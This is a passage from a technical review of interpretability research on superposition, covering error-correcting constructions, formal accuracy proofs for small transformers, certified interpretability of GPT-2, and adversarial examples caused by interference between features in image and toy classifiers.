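The bound keeps the same order even if the network is wrong on any fixed fraction below half of a suitable set of test inputs, because the remaining answers still distinguish enough of the functions. It weakens to order m′ bits if the network may make some errors and may also give its outputs in any sequence.

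The bound applies to a network that must be able to compute any function in a large family. Computing the ANDs of all pairs in a fixed order is a single function with a short description. This is how Hänni and colleagues can make so many ANDs readable with so few neurons. A later layer that uses particular ones of these ANDs still needs weights to select them.

### What the constructions prove and leave out

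These constructions show that a network can use superposition and still have clean interfaces between layers. In Adler and Shavit's network, features outnumber neurons in every layer, but each layer still meets a worst-case contract. An engineer could replace one layer with another that meets the same contract and keep the rest of the proof, as with Hoare's subroutines.

The contracts depend on features being either on or off. Rounding can remove an error of 0.2 because no correct value lies between 0 and 1. If a feature can take any value in that range, 0.8 may be a correct value or a 1 with an error of 0.2, and rounding would destroy the information. A part that passes on a graded value faithfully has L = 1, so errors of 0.01 per layer can add up to 1 after 100 layers. A network could encode the value in several on/off features, like the digits of a binary number, but this would take up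 more of the limited number of features that can be active at once.

Dense features, which are on for a large share of inputs, can exceed that limit. So can a group of features that tend to come on together, although correlation does no harm within the limit, because the worst-case versions cover every combination up to it. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether even a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse.

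Both designs also replace the whole activation vector at each layer. A transformer layer only adds to the residual stream, so it would also have to cancel the old errors.

The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. There is some evidence that it can. Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Adler, Alistarh and Shavit that found patterns resembling output channels in two-layer networks trained on sparse AND formulas. But a readable AND inside a trained network is weak evidence that training produced it or that a later layer uses it, because Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random weights already makes the AND of every pair of features readable.

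### The compressed-computation dispute

Researchers disagree, because of a small test case, about whether training leads networks to compute in superposition at all. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, most of which are zero at any time. A network without superposition could compute 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignore the rest, which would give an average squared error of 0.0833 per active input. The trained network had a lower error on sparse inputs, apparently because it computed more functions than it had neurons.

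Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The network stored its 100 inputs along random, slightly overlapping directions in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, and its target output was x + ReLU(x). Reading the stream back gave x − Mx, where M is a matrix made from the overlaps. To reach the target, the neurons had to produce

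$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx$$

Training therefore favoured weights that cancelled the interference in the stream as well as weights that computed ReLUs.

Bhagat and colleagues tested whether this second job explained the advantage. The advantage disappeared when they removed M from the target, and a network trained with M returned to the simple strategy's error as soon as they continued training it without M. Making a random M larger lowered the error up to a point and then raised it. The neurons' directions also lay mostly in the 50-dimensional subspace where M had its strongest effect. They couldn't fully explain the trained network, though. Weights they built from M alone beat the simple strategy but did not match the trained network.

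Changing the training objective restored the evidence for superposition. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, and M with it. With squared error, the network still computed ReLUs for half the inputs and ignored the others. When they penalised the fourth power of the error instead, it computed all 100 ReLUs about equally well, and the simple strategy's loss was about 28 times higher. Every exponent they tried above 2 spread the error in this way. Higher powers give large errors more weight. Sixteen errors of 0.25 produce the same total loss as one error of 1 under squared error, but only a sixteenth as much under the fourth power.

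The trained network gives each input a code of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codes. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one input's activation values onto the neurons of another input's code, the other input's output was always the strongest. The codes resemble the random ones in Hänni and colleagues' design. Given the codes, a description with three adjustable numbers comes within 13% of the trained network's loss. This evidence is much stronger than a low loss alone, which had misled researchers in the first experiment.

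Heimersheim co-authored all three papers, and their results are compatible. The modified network probably computes in superposition, although the original probably did not. It is unclear which network is more like a language model, because language models are trained to predict words accurately rather than to minimize a power of the error in each feature.

Even the modified network has no correction step. It outputs only about 81% of the right value, because smaller active outputs cause less interference in inactive ones. After ten such layers in sequence, a value of 1 would shrink to about 0.12. Scaling the outputs back up would increase the interference by the same factor. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether deeper networks would learn correction layers.

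### Signs of correction in language models

The same two researchers, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, looked for error correction in six language models with between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters (*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, 2026). They disturbed the residual stream at an early layer and measured how much this changed the stream near the end. Small disturbances had little effect, as they would if later layers removed them. But a layer that corrects errors should also let real features through, so it should respond more to a disturbance along one feature direction than to an equally large disturbance along a mixture of two.

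To estimate feature directions, they compared activations on matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then pushed along pairs of these directions in different proportions and recorded how large a push had to be to cause a set amount of change. With the strengths along the two directions scaled so that either alone needs a push of 1, the results fit a curve

$$u^p + v^p = 1$$

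If p is 2, only the overall size of the push matters. The median p was about 2.3 for the estimated feature directions and about 2.0 for random directions, and all six models had values above 2.

The effect is small. At p = 2.3, an even mixture needs a push only about 5% larger than a single direction does. If the layer had a fully separate threshold for each feature, the push would have to be 41% larger. Errors in the estimated directions probably hide part of the effect. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 and fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated the directions away from the true ones.

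Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that later layers might instead be pulling unusual activations back towards typical ones, without treating individual features separately. The measurements are medians over 30 short text samples. They suggest that language models dampen some disturbances on typical inputs, but they don't give a tolerance below which an error is certain to disappear, like the 1/4 in Adler and Shavit's network.

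## Formal proofs about small trained models

The networks in the previous section come with proofs because their designers chose the weights. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves a lower bound on the accuracy of a small transformer whose weights came from ordinary training. The proof uses an analysis of what each part of the transformer does.

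### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each from a different random starting point, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has 32 dimensions, one attention head and no neurons. Their average accuracy over all 16.8 million possible sequences is 99.92%.

The networks all solve the task in much the same way. The attention head gives each number a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and passes on a mixture of the numbers in those proportions. The score rises by about 1.2 each time the number increases by 1, so 41 gets about 3.4 times the weight of 40. The mixture therefore consists mostly of the largest number, which the network outputs. The last number in the sequence also has a small effect on the output through a path that bypasses the head.

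Running a network on every sequence proves its accuracy exactly, but each extra number in the sequence multiplies the computation required by at least 64. Gross and colleagues looked for compact proofs, which take far less computation. Each consists of a program that computes a lower bound on accuracy from the weights, and a mathematical argument that this bound never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The bound therefore remains valid even if the explanation of the network behind it is mistaken, though the mistake can make it low.

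The cubic proof, so called because its computation grows with the cube of the size of the number range, uses the division into paths. It needs to check only four-number sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The network is right on any four-number sequence if it is right on every one of these simpler sequences that uses only the original's numbers and has the same largest and last number.

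The subcubic proofs also use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number. They group together all numbers well below the largest and assume that each disrupts the output as much as the worst one in the group could. They count a sequence as an error if its second-largest number is too close to the largest, which rules out about 7% of sequences for the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely.

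| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy bound |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% (exact) |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Subcubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Subcubic, without the correction for shared inputs | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Subcubic, attention scores simplified | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Subcubic, attention scores never multiplied out | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times less computation than running every sequence and loses less than five percentage points. It also works for longer sequences. When the task is to find the largest of 20 numbers, running every sequence would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, while the cubic proof gives an average bound of 88.4% in under two minutes. The proofs in the last two rows save no computation over the ordinary subcubic proof because the networks are so small, and would do so only for larger networks.

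These bounds combine the two kinds of guarantee. The cubic proof certifies individual sequences, so its 95.3% is the share of sequences on which it proves the network is right. The guarantee for each certified sequence holds regardless of how often that sequence occurs.

The correction for shared inputs matters because two parts of a network often depend on the same number. Suppose one part adds between 0 and 10 to the right answer's lead, depending on that number, and another subtracts the same amount. The total is always 0. If a proof finds the worst case for each part separately, it gets 0 from the first and −10 from the second, for a total of −10, although no single number produces both. Gross and colleagues avoid most of this loss by moving the average effect of one part into the other before finding the worst case. Without this step, the bound falls by half.

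### The understood part and the remainder

The attention scores form a table M with 64 rows and 64 columns. The entry M_{q,t} is the score that number t receives when the last number in the sequence is q. A technique called singular value decomposition splits such a table into simple patterns ordered by strength. In these networks, the strongest pattern is about 620 times stronger than the second, and it consists of scores that rise with t and hardly depend on q. A proof can therefore write

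$$M = S + R$$

where S is the understood part and R is the remainder. To show that the network attends more to t than to a smaller number t′, the proof uses

$$M_{q,t} - M_{q,t'} \ge S_{q,t} - S_{q,t'} - \max_{i,j}(R_{q,i} - R_{q,j})$$

The last term is the largest gap between any two entries in row q of the remainder. The explanation doesn't show which entries are large, so the proof has to assume that the remainder always favours the wrong number by that full amount.

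In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, the remainder has little effect. After they removed the strongest patterns, the largest gap in any row was about 0.33, compared with the 1.2 that each step in size adds. Proving this with little computation is difficult because M is the product of four smaller matrices, and the most compact proofs try to avoid multiplying them out. These proofs have to bound the remainder of each matrix separately and then combine the bounds.

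Gross and colleagues proved that the gap was at most 1.0 by first multiplying some of the matrices together. Combining the maximum stretch of a vector by each separate matrix gave a bound of 7.6. A method that needs less computation, growing only in proportion to the number of weights, gave 17, equivalent to 14 steps in size. A cruder method, which measures each matrix by the sum of its squared entries, gave about 480. With the rest of the proof handled in the same way, going from the bound of 1.0 to the bound of 17 cut the accuracy bound for that network from 64% to 29%.

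### Compounding structureless errors

Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless errors. Two small remainder matrices show how it arises:

$$R_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.01 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Neither matrix can produce an output longer than 0.3 times its input. A proof that uses only this fact must allow for an output up to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 times the input's length when the two are applied in sequence. Their actual product shrinks every input to 0.003 of its length, 30 times less than the bound, because each matrix removes almost everything the other lets through. With four such pairs in separate parts of a network, the proof would have to add four bounds of 0.09, for a total error bound of 0.36 instead of 0.012.

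A short proof could handle this example by stating the pattern, but a structureless remainder has no known pattern shorter than the full list of its entries. In the four-number network, each entry in the product of the four remainders is a sum of 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 terms. If the terms are similar in size, the sum is typically about 181 times the size of one term when their signs are random, and 32,768 times that size when all the signs agree. The fixed weights may be close to one of these cases, but finding out requires multiplying the remainders.

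The worst-case allowance is therefore a drawback of keeping the proof short. It is unnecessary for a network with 32 dimensions, since a computer can multiply the matrices instantly. It becomes a serious obstacle in a large model with many layers, where running every input is impossible. Gross and colleagues speculate that there may often be no short, understandable reason why errors don't build up across layers.

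### Proofs for networks with ReLU neurons

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the method to a layer of neurons. Their networks add two numbers a and b and output the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had described what goes into the neurons and what comes out, but checked the step in between by trying every input.

Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral. For each of a few frequencies k, the exact version is

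$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron has its own angle φ and supplies one rectangle in an estimate of the area under the curve. The part of the curve that needs bounding has a slope of at most 2, which limits each rectangle's error. Adding these limits gives one bound for every a, b and c, and the work required is proportional to the number of neurons.

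In the main network, the bound on the relative error was between 48% and 70%, depending on the frequency, while the real error was only 3% to 5%. The rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, and the resulting errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues had no efficient way to account for this. Their bound also covers only the error of the neuron layer and doesn't give an accuracy for the whole network.

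Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, obtained accuracy bounds for networks with ReLU neurons. Each network receives two rearrangements of five objects and must output the result of doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible pairs.

The proof first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. This network is symmetric, so running it on one input gives the margin by which the right answer wins on every input. The proof then bounds how far the real network's outputs can be from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this bound, the real network must also be right.

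The bound was at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, and the proof ran about three times faster than trying every input. For roughly half of the networks, the bound was 0%, even though they were accurate. On inspection, many of these networks did not match the explanation. For example, some lacked some of the neurons it describes.

An earlier explanation of the same kind of network gave a bound of 0% every time. Its proponents had supported it by altering parts of a network and observing the effects, but Wu and colleagues got similar results on a network the explanation couldn't apply to. A high bound is therefore much stronger evidence for an explanation than a successful experiment of this kind. A low bound is harder to interpret because either the explanation may be wrong or the proof may be wasteful. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations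 for accuracy and simplicity.

All of these networks have a single nonlinear step, either in the attention head or in one layer of neurons, so the proofs have not yet required handling errors that can grow as they pass through successive nonlinear layers.

### Superposition or training noise

The published measurements don't establish how much of the unexplained remainder is interference between features that share dimensions. The amount may differ from one part of a network to another.

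In the four-number networks, the case for superposition is strongest in the path that copies numbers to the output. This path has to distinguish 64 numbers using 32 dimensions, so some of their directions must overlap. The proof for this path was the part that Gross and colleagues failed to shorten. They link this to not knowing how the network copies so many numbers through so few dimensions.

The remainder in the attention scores is more ambiguous. Its four component matrices look like random noise, but when Gross and colleagues replaced the entries with random draws from the same distribution, the largest gap was about 0.23, compared with 0.33 in the real network. That difference is about four standard deviations, so the remainder isn't purely random. Its errors are bigger for larger numbers, and Gross and colleagues suggest that training can leave errors there because the largest number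 tends to be further ahead of the others. Either interference or leftover noise could follow that pattern.

Bounds can be loose even without crowding. The modular addition networks have 128 dimensions for 60 input symbols, so every symbol could have its own perpendicular direction, but the bounds are still about ten times the real error or more. They are loose because the neurons' angles are irregularly spaced.

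A more direct test would be to train the four-number network with 64 or more dimensions. If the remainder shrank greatly, that would point to interference. If it stayed about the same, most of it would probably be training noise. The distinction affects the length of a proof only if interference has a pattern with a short description, such as a list of which features overlap.

### Certificates for larger models

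*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that compact proofs still work only on small models, as do methods that search for circuits with provable guarantees. Researchers have been able to work with larger models by proving less about them.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. For a given input, they asked whether an attention head would still attend most to the same word if every number in the input's encoding changed slightly. They tested two first-layer heads that earlier researchers had identified as detecting repeated names. For changes of up to 0.0005, they proved this for one head on all 60 test sentences and for the other on only one sentence.

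The certificates get weaker with depth. For changes of up to 0.001, Zhang and colleagues certified 70% of attention targets in the first layer, close to the 73% that survived their attacks. In the second layer they certified 48%, although 78% survived the attacks. The results beyond the first layer are not complete proofs, because they depend on an error term that the researchers estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor.

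The certified regions are too small to contain any other actual sentence. They allow changes of 0.001 to 0.002, which by Zhang and colleagues' calibration is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest sentence made by replacing one word or word fragment.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, came closer to a contract for a single part. They studied sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate what a layer computes. For a set of activations around a given input, they proved a limit δ on how far the output of the autoencoder or transcoder can be from the original. In GPT-2, the proven limits were looser in later layers. The actual discrepancies found using attacks were also larger there, so the proof method doesn't fully explain the looser limits. Retraining one autoencoder with the proof in mind reduced its limit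 by about 90%.

These contracts lack a proof that the earlier layers satisfy their assumptions. Ladner and Althoff built each layer's set from activations they observed for altered versions of the input, because current methods can't carry the full set of possible inputs through the whole model. An altered input they did not try could produce activations outside the set.

Another approach is to change the model to make it easier to check. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes installing a symbolic program as a circuit's attention mechanism, then adjusting only parameters that have no effect without that program. A solver can then confirm that the circuit matches its description or return a counterexample. The guarantee covers one circuit on a stated set of inputs, not an entire language model.

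### Heuristic arguments in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that no longer requiring worst-case bounds may be a way around structureless errors. They point to a 2022 paper by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that funded Gross and colleagues' project. The paper proposes heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. If there is no known connection between X and Y, a heuristic argument estimates the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y. Anyone who finds a connection can add it to the argument and update the estimate.

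For the four remainder matrices, such an argument would rest on the presumption that the signs of the 32,768 terms are unrelated. The terms should then mostly cancel, so the estimated error would be the size of hundreds of terms instead of tens of thousands. The understood part S would stay in the calculation as before.

The random replacement described above amounts to a small test of this presumption. Treating the entries as unrelated gives a largest gap of 0.23, about 30% below the true value of 0.33. This estimate is far more accurate than the proven bound of 17, which was about 50 times too high, but underestimating the gap is unsafe. Here the error would do no harm, because 0.33 is still well below the 1.2 that separates neighbouring numbers. With a narrower margin, the same error could lead someone to approve a network that fails.

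The method is also far from ready for language models. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies ReLU-type networks with random weights, where the presumption has the best chance of being true. Even for these networks, nobody knows whether such estimates can match ordinary sampling when the network is very deep. Trained networks and networks chosen by an adversary remain a major challenge. Both would probably require information about how the weights were produced, since that process creates hidden connections. Another open problem is how to handle inputs such as real text, which have no simple mathematical description.

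Heuristic estimates are also harder to combine than Hoare's contracts. Combining two of them requires the further assumption that the unexplained errors in one part are unrelated to those in the other. Like an average-case guarantee, this assumption may no longer hold after someone retrains a part, or on inputs chosen to make the errors coincide.

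## Controlled attacks that exploit interference

A bound that holds on typical inputs can fail when an attacker chooses an input for which all the interference on a reading pushes in the same direction. This can produce an adversarial example, an input changed so slightly that the right answer stays the same but the network gets it wrong. Several teams have tested whether superposition causes this weakness by attacking small networks in which they controlled how much the features overlapped.

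### How tiny changes add up

Suppose an attacker wants to raise the reading of one feature in the same idealised layer, with 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, overlaps of 0.03 or −0.03, and a detection threshold of 0.5. The attacker changes each of the other 9,999 features by 0.00167, raising those with positive overlaps and lowering the rest. Each change adds only 0.00005 to the reading, but together they add 0.5. The perturbation vector has length 0.17. A perturbation of the same length with random signs would typically move the reading by 0.005, a hundred times less.

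A perturbation of length B to the other features can move a feature's reading by up to B times the square root of that feature's total squared overlap with them. The average total in this layer is at least 9 however the directions are arranged, so an attacker can move at least one feature's reading by 3B.

A cap on the number of active features doesn't protect against this attack, which makes thousands of features very slightly nonzero. The contract that allows at most 16 active features applies only when all the others are exactly zero. It would also have to limit the combined size of the small values.

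Gorton and Lewis point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) that a ReLU's negative offset fails for the same reason, since the combined interference can exceed it. They add that an attacker can repeat the method at each layer, using the false features from one layer to create more in the next.

### The best attack on a small classifier

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out the most effective attack on a simple linear network. In the simplest version, the network receives one number per class, the evidence for that class, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The network writes the evidence for class i along a direction v_i, in a space with fewer dimensions than there are classes. It scores each class by taking a dot product with a second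 direction, w_i, and picks the highest score. To raise the score of class k relative to class j, the best perturbation of a given length changes each input in proportion to

$$\delta_i \propto \langle v_i,\, w_k - w_j\rangle$$

The attack therefore uses every class whose direction overlaps with w_k − w_j, even classes unrelated to k or j.

Suppose there are three classes in a plane, each written and read along the same direction: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71). With evidence x₁, x₂ and x₃, the scores are

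$$z_1 = x_1 + 0.71x_3, \quad z_2 = x_2 - 0.71x_3, \quad z_3 = x_3 + 0.71(x_1 - x_2)$$

The network is right whenever only one class has any evidence. When the evidence for the three classes is 0.40, 0.60 and 0, the scores are 0.40, 0.60 and −0.14, so the network correctly picks class 2. The best attack towards class 1 changes the three inputs in the proportions 1, −1 and 1.41. A perturbation of length 0.11 in this direction changes the evidence to 0.455, 0.545 and 0.078, and the scores to 0.51, 0.49 and 0.01. The network now picks class 1, although class 2 still has the most evidence.

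If each class had its own dimension, the scores would equal the evidence, and any change that altered the network's answer would also alter the right answer. The attack also depends on how the directions are arranged. If the third direction were (0.71, 0.71), the third input would add equally to the first two scores and so would not contribute to this attack.

### Varying the crowding

Stevinson and colleagues trained such networks and attacked them with a standard method that repeatedly adjusts the input in the direction that most increases the network's error. The attacks closely matched the formula, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. The similarity was 0 for random perturbations. But this agreement provides little evidence about superposition, because in a linear network the formula describes the best attack even when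 all the directions are perpendicular.

Changing how many classes share a dimension is a better test. The table gives robust accuracy, the share of inputs the network classifies correctly after an attack of length 0.2.

| Width | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
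| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

At a fixed width, robust accuracy fell steadily as the number of classes rose. The added difficulty of separating more classes can't explain the whole fall, because the network with 10 classes in five dimensions kept 87.2% accuracy, while the one with 8 classes in two dimensions kept only 11.1%.

With one class per dimension, the networks learned perpendicular directions, and none of the 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. The table still shows some errors in that column, perhaps because robust accuracy also counts mistakes that the network would have made without an attack. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct answer.

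Stevinson and colleagues then kept one class direction perpendicular to all the others during training. Attacks among the remaining, overlapping classes left the inputs of the perpendicular class unchanged. The paper reports no figures for this experiment, but the result follows from the formula, because a direction perpendicular to both w_j and w_k is also perpendicular to their difference.

This protects the reading of the perpendicular class, but not necessarily the decision that uses it. A part that compares several readings is only as well protected as the least protected one. If the example above has a fourth class with its own dimension, and the network receives evidence of 0.40, 0, 0 and 0.50, it correctly picks class 4. Raising the third input to 0.15 leaves the score of class 4 at 0.50 but raises the score of class 1 to 0.51, so the network picks class 1 instead.

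### Why some attacks work on other networks

An attack designed for one network often works on another trained separately. The formula gives a possible reason, because it depends only on dot products between directions, which a rotation leaves unchanged. Two networks with completely different weights can therefore have the same weak points.

Stevinson and colleagues varied which inputs tended to occur together in the training data and measured how often attacks transferred between training runs. Their networks represented seven classes in two dimensions. When the inputs were independent, different runs arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs came in linked pairs, 33% transferred. When neighbouring classes around a circle tended to be active together, almost every run learned the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

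An attacker might therefore only need to train another network on similar data, without access to the original. Replacing a part with a newly trained one would also leave the weakness in place if the data caused training to produce the same arrangement again.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Image classifiers have many layers between the pixels and the final scores, so the simple formula might not apply to them. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers to sort pictures into 10 classes, passing the final activations through a narrow layer just before the scores. For each successful attack, they compared the actual changes in the uninvolved classes' scores with those predicted from the overlaps. The correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional narrow layer and 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one.

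They found a similar pattern without a narrow layer. Stronger weight decay, a training method that penalises large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Overlap in the last layer thus predicts the form of an attack, but it doesn't determine whether the attack succeeds. Widening the narrow layer from two dimensions to ten, which gave it room for every class, raised ordinary accuracy from 58% to 89% but accuracy under attack only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Stevinson and colleagues see this as evidence that the weakness isn't simply a lack of capacity. Interference in earlier layers or something other than superposition could account for the remaining vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, but not that it is necessary.

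Before looking for the effect in earlier layers, Gorton and Lewis studied the 2022 toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions. An attack on that model is a small change to the input that makes the network reconstruct it badly. According to Shi and colleagues, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed in the original experiments. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 versions with different sparsities. When they used attacks calculated from the weights, they found a correlation of about 0.99 between features per dimension and vulnerability. With a gradient-based attack, vulnerability also rose overall but dipped when the features formed opposite pairs. They conjecture that some arrangements of features are less vulnerable than others with the same number of features per dimension.

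Adversarial training, which includes attacked inputs in the training data, produced networks that stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair compared in detail, the average interference in the ordinary network was about twice that in the adversarially trained one.

Nobody can directly set the amount of superposition in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used indirect measures. They trained sparse autoencoders on four stages of ResNet18 image classifiers that had received different degrees of adversarial training. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust classifiers more accurately, which is consistent with those classifiers having less superposition. Attacks also activated more features. At the last stage, a strong attack raised the average number from 126 on ordinary images to 351, but a weaker, single-step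 attack raised it only to 128.

Gorton and Lewis could think of no other reason for the lower reconstruction error. Shi and colleagues are more cautious, because nobody has tested whether adversarial training makes activations easier to reconstruct in some other way. The rise in active features might also have another explanation, since an autoencoder trained on ordinary images might use extra features simply because an attacked image is unusual.

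### Does robust training reduce superposition?

If superposition were the main cause of adversarial examples, robust training should reduce it everywhere. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it doesn't. They calculated each autoencoder feature's share p_i of the total activation and defined the effective number of features as

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

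If four features have equal shares of the activation, F = 4. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, F is about 2.6. The paper's measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons.

The effect of adversarial training on the effective number of features depended on the difficulty of the task and the size of the network. On tasks with two classes, it increased the number, at most doubling it. On tasks with ten classes, it generally reduced the number, by up to 60%. Single-layer networks with 8 hidden neurons lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained features even on tasks with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on ten classes of images, early layers lost up to half their features and deep layers gained up to four times as many. The gains in the deep layers disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide.

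This complicates Gorton and Lewis's account, though the two sets of results may be compatible. Their toy model always had far more potential features than dimensions, so it couldn't show what happens when a network has spare dimensions. Their ResNet18 had to distinguish the many classes of ImageNet, a large image collection, and that harder task might explain why its superposition seemed to fall. The two teams also measured different things. A count of effective features doesn't measure how much their directions overlap, so a network with spare dimensions could gain features without gaining interference. Bereska and colleagues warn that their counts depend on how the autoencoder was trained and are mainly useful for comparing networks.

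*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) suggests why crowded networks lose features. Elimadi used the same toy model but gave it 30 strong features (values up to 6) and 70 weak ones (values up to 0.2). Adversarial training dropped all 70 weak features and none of the strong ones at all four sparsity levels tested. Ordinary training kept every feature at the two highest levels.

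The experiment made this outcome very likely. Its attacks were a tenth as long as the average input. At the highest sparsity, about three strong features are active at once, so a typical attack is about 1 unit long, which is five times the largest value a weak feature can have. An attacker could therefore erase or fake a weak feature completely without using any overlap between features. The result shows that robust training can reduce superposition by discarding fragile features, but it doesn't show that interference made them fragile.

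Some evidence suggests that the same happens in language models. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained GPT-2 small further, with and without attacks on the vectors that encode each word. A sparse autoencoder reconstructed the activations of the version trained with attacks with 2.65% lower squared error. When choosing the right name to finish a sentence, this version had 26% fewer active features at the relevant positions and was almost as accurate. But its score on a second task, choosing a year later than a given one, fell from 0.67 to 0.44. The attacks added arbitrary numbers to the word vectors, so they don't correspond to real text.

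The studies agree most about networks with little spare capacity, where robust training usually leaves fewer features. A network with enough capacity for its task can become more robust while representing more features.

### Fragile patterns in the data

In an influential 2019 paper, Ilyas and colleagues argued that images contain patterns that help to predict the right label but that a tiny change can erase or reverse. Their explanation doesn't mention superposition, and a network that relies on these patterns is easy to fool even if it stores them without interference. As evidence, they attacked images so that a network mislabelled them, then trained a new network on those images with the wrong labels. The new network still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled images, which suggests that the attacks had added patterns that do help to predict labels.

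Gorton and Lewis reply that the attacks might instead encode combinations of useful features that interfere with one another. That would also explain the result, so the experiment doesn't settle the question.

Stevinson and colleagues' experiments with small classifiers do distinguish between the two explanations, at least for that task. The right answer depends only on which class has the most evidence, so the networks have no fragile shortcuts to learn. Attacks still succeed when the classes share dimensions, but fail when each class has its own. Only 5% of attacks transferred between networks trained on the same kind of independent inputs. Far more should have transferred if the weak points depended on the data alone.

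Elimadi's toy model supports the other side, because an attacker can fake a weak feature in it even when that feature has its own dimension. The two causes can therefore operate separately or together. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that a feature may be robust when its direction is perpendicular to the ones a decision depends on, and fragile otherwise. Researchers can't yet measure each cause's share in a real image classifier, because they have no way to change the overlaps without also changing the features.

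Amplification is another possible cause. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) shows that networks whose weights are easy to compress tend to stretch inputs strongly along a few directions. A perturbation along one of those directions can grow until it outweighs the original input. The weakness persisted under adversarial training, and the argument doesn't depend on what the directions represent. Stevinson and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that paper, respond that compression alone doesn't determine the attack. The two arrangements of three classes above both use all of the same plane, but only one makes the third class useful to an attacker.

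### What it takes to shield one part

For a part that takes a dot product with a direction r, a change of δ_i in each feature i moves the reading by

$$\sum_i \delta_i \langle r, v_i\rangle$$

The reading is safe from interference if the reading direction r is perpendicular to the written direction of every feature outside the part's interface. Those outside features can overlap with one another by any amount. If the part compares two readings, the written directions of the outside features need only be perpendicular to the difference between the two reading directions.

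Near-perpendicular directions are much less secure. If 10,000 outside features each have an overlap of only 0.01 with r, a perturbation of length B can still move the reading by B.

Complete shielding uses up one dimension for each protected reading, because all the unprotected features must fit into the remaining dimensions. In the layer with 10,000 features and 1,000 dimensions, protecting 100 features raises the lowest possible average total squared overlap per remaining feature from 9 to 10. Protecting 500 raises it to 18, and protecting 900 raises it to 90. Engineers could shield a small number of safety-critical features this way, but not most of what a crowded layer stores.

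The effect on performance is less clear. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) reports that a language model can keep its performance on one task after fine-tuning that forces its activations to be sparse combinations of nearly perpendicular features. The paper does not show whether this makes the model harder to attack.

Even complete shielding protects only the reading of a feature. If an attacker causes an earlier layer to write "this text is French" about an English text, a perfectly shielded direction will pass the false value to the next part unchanged. A guarantee for the whole network would therefore also have to cover the layers that compute the feature, and how much they amplify small changes to the input.

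## Whether sparse dictionaries recover stable parts

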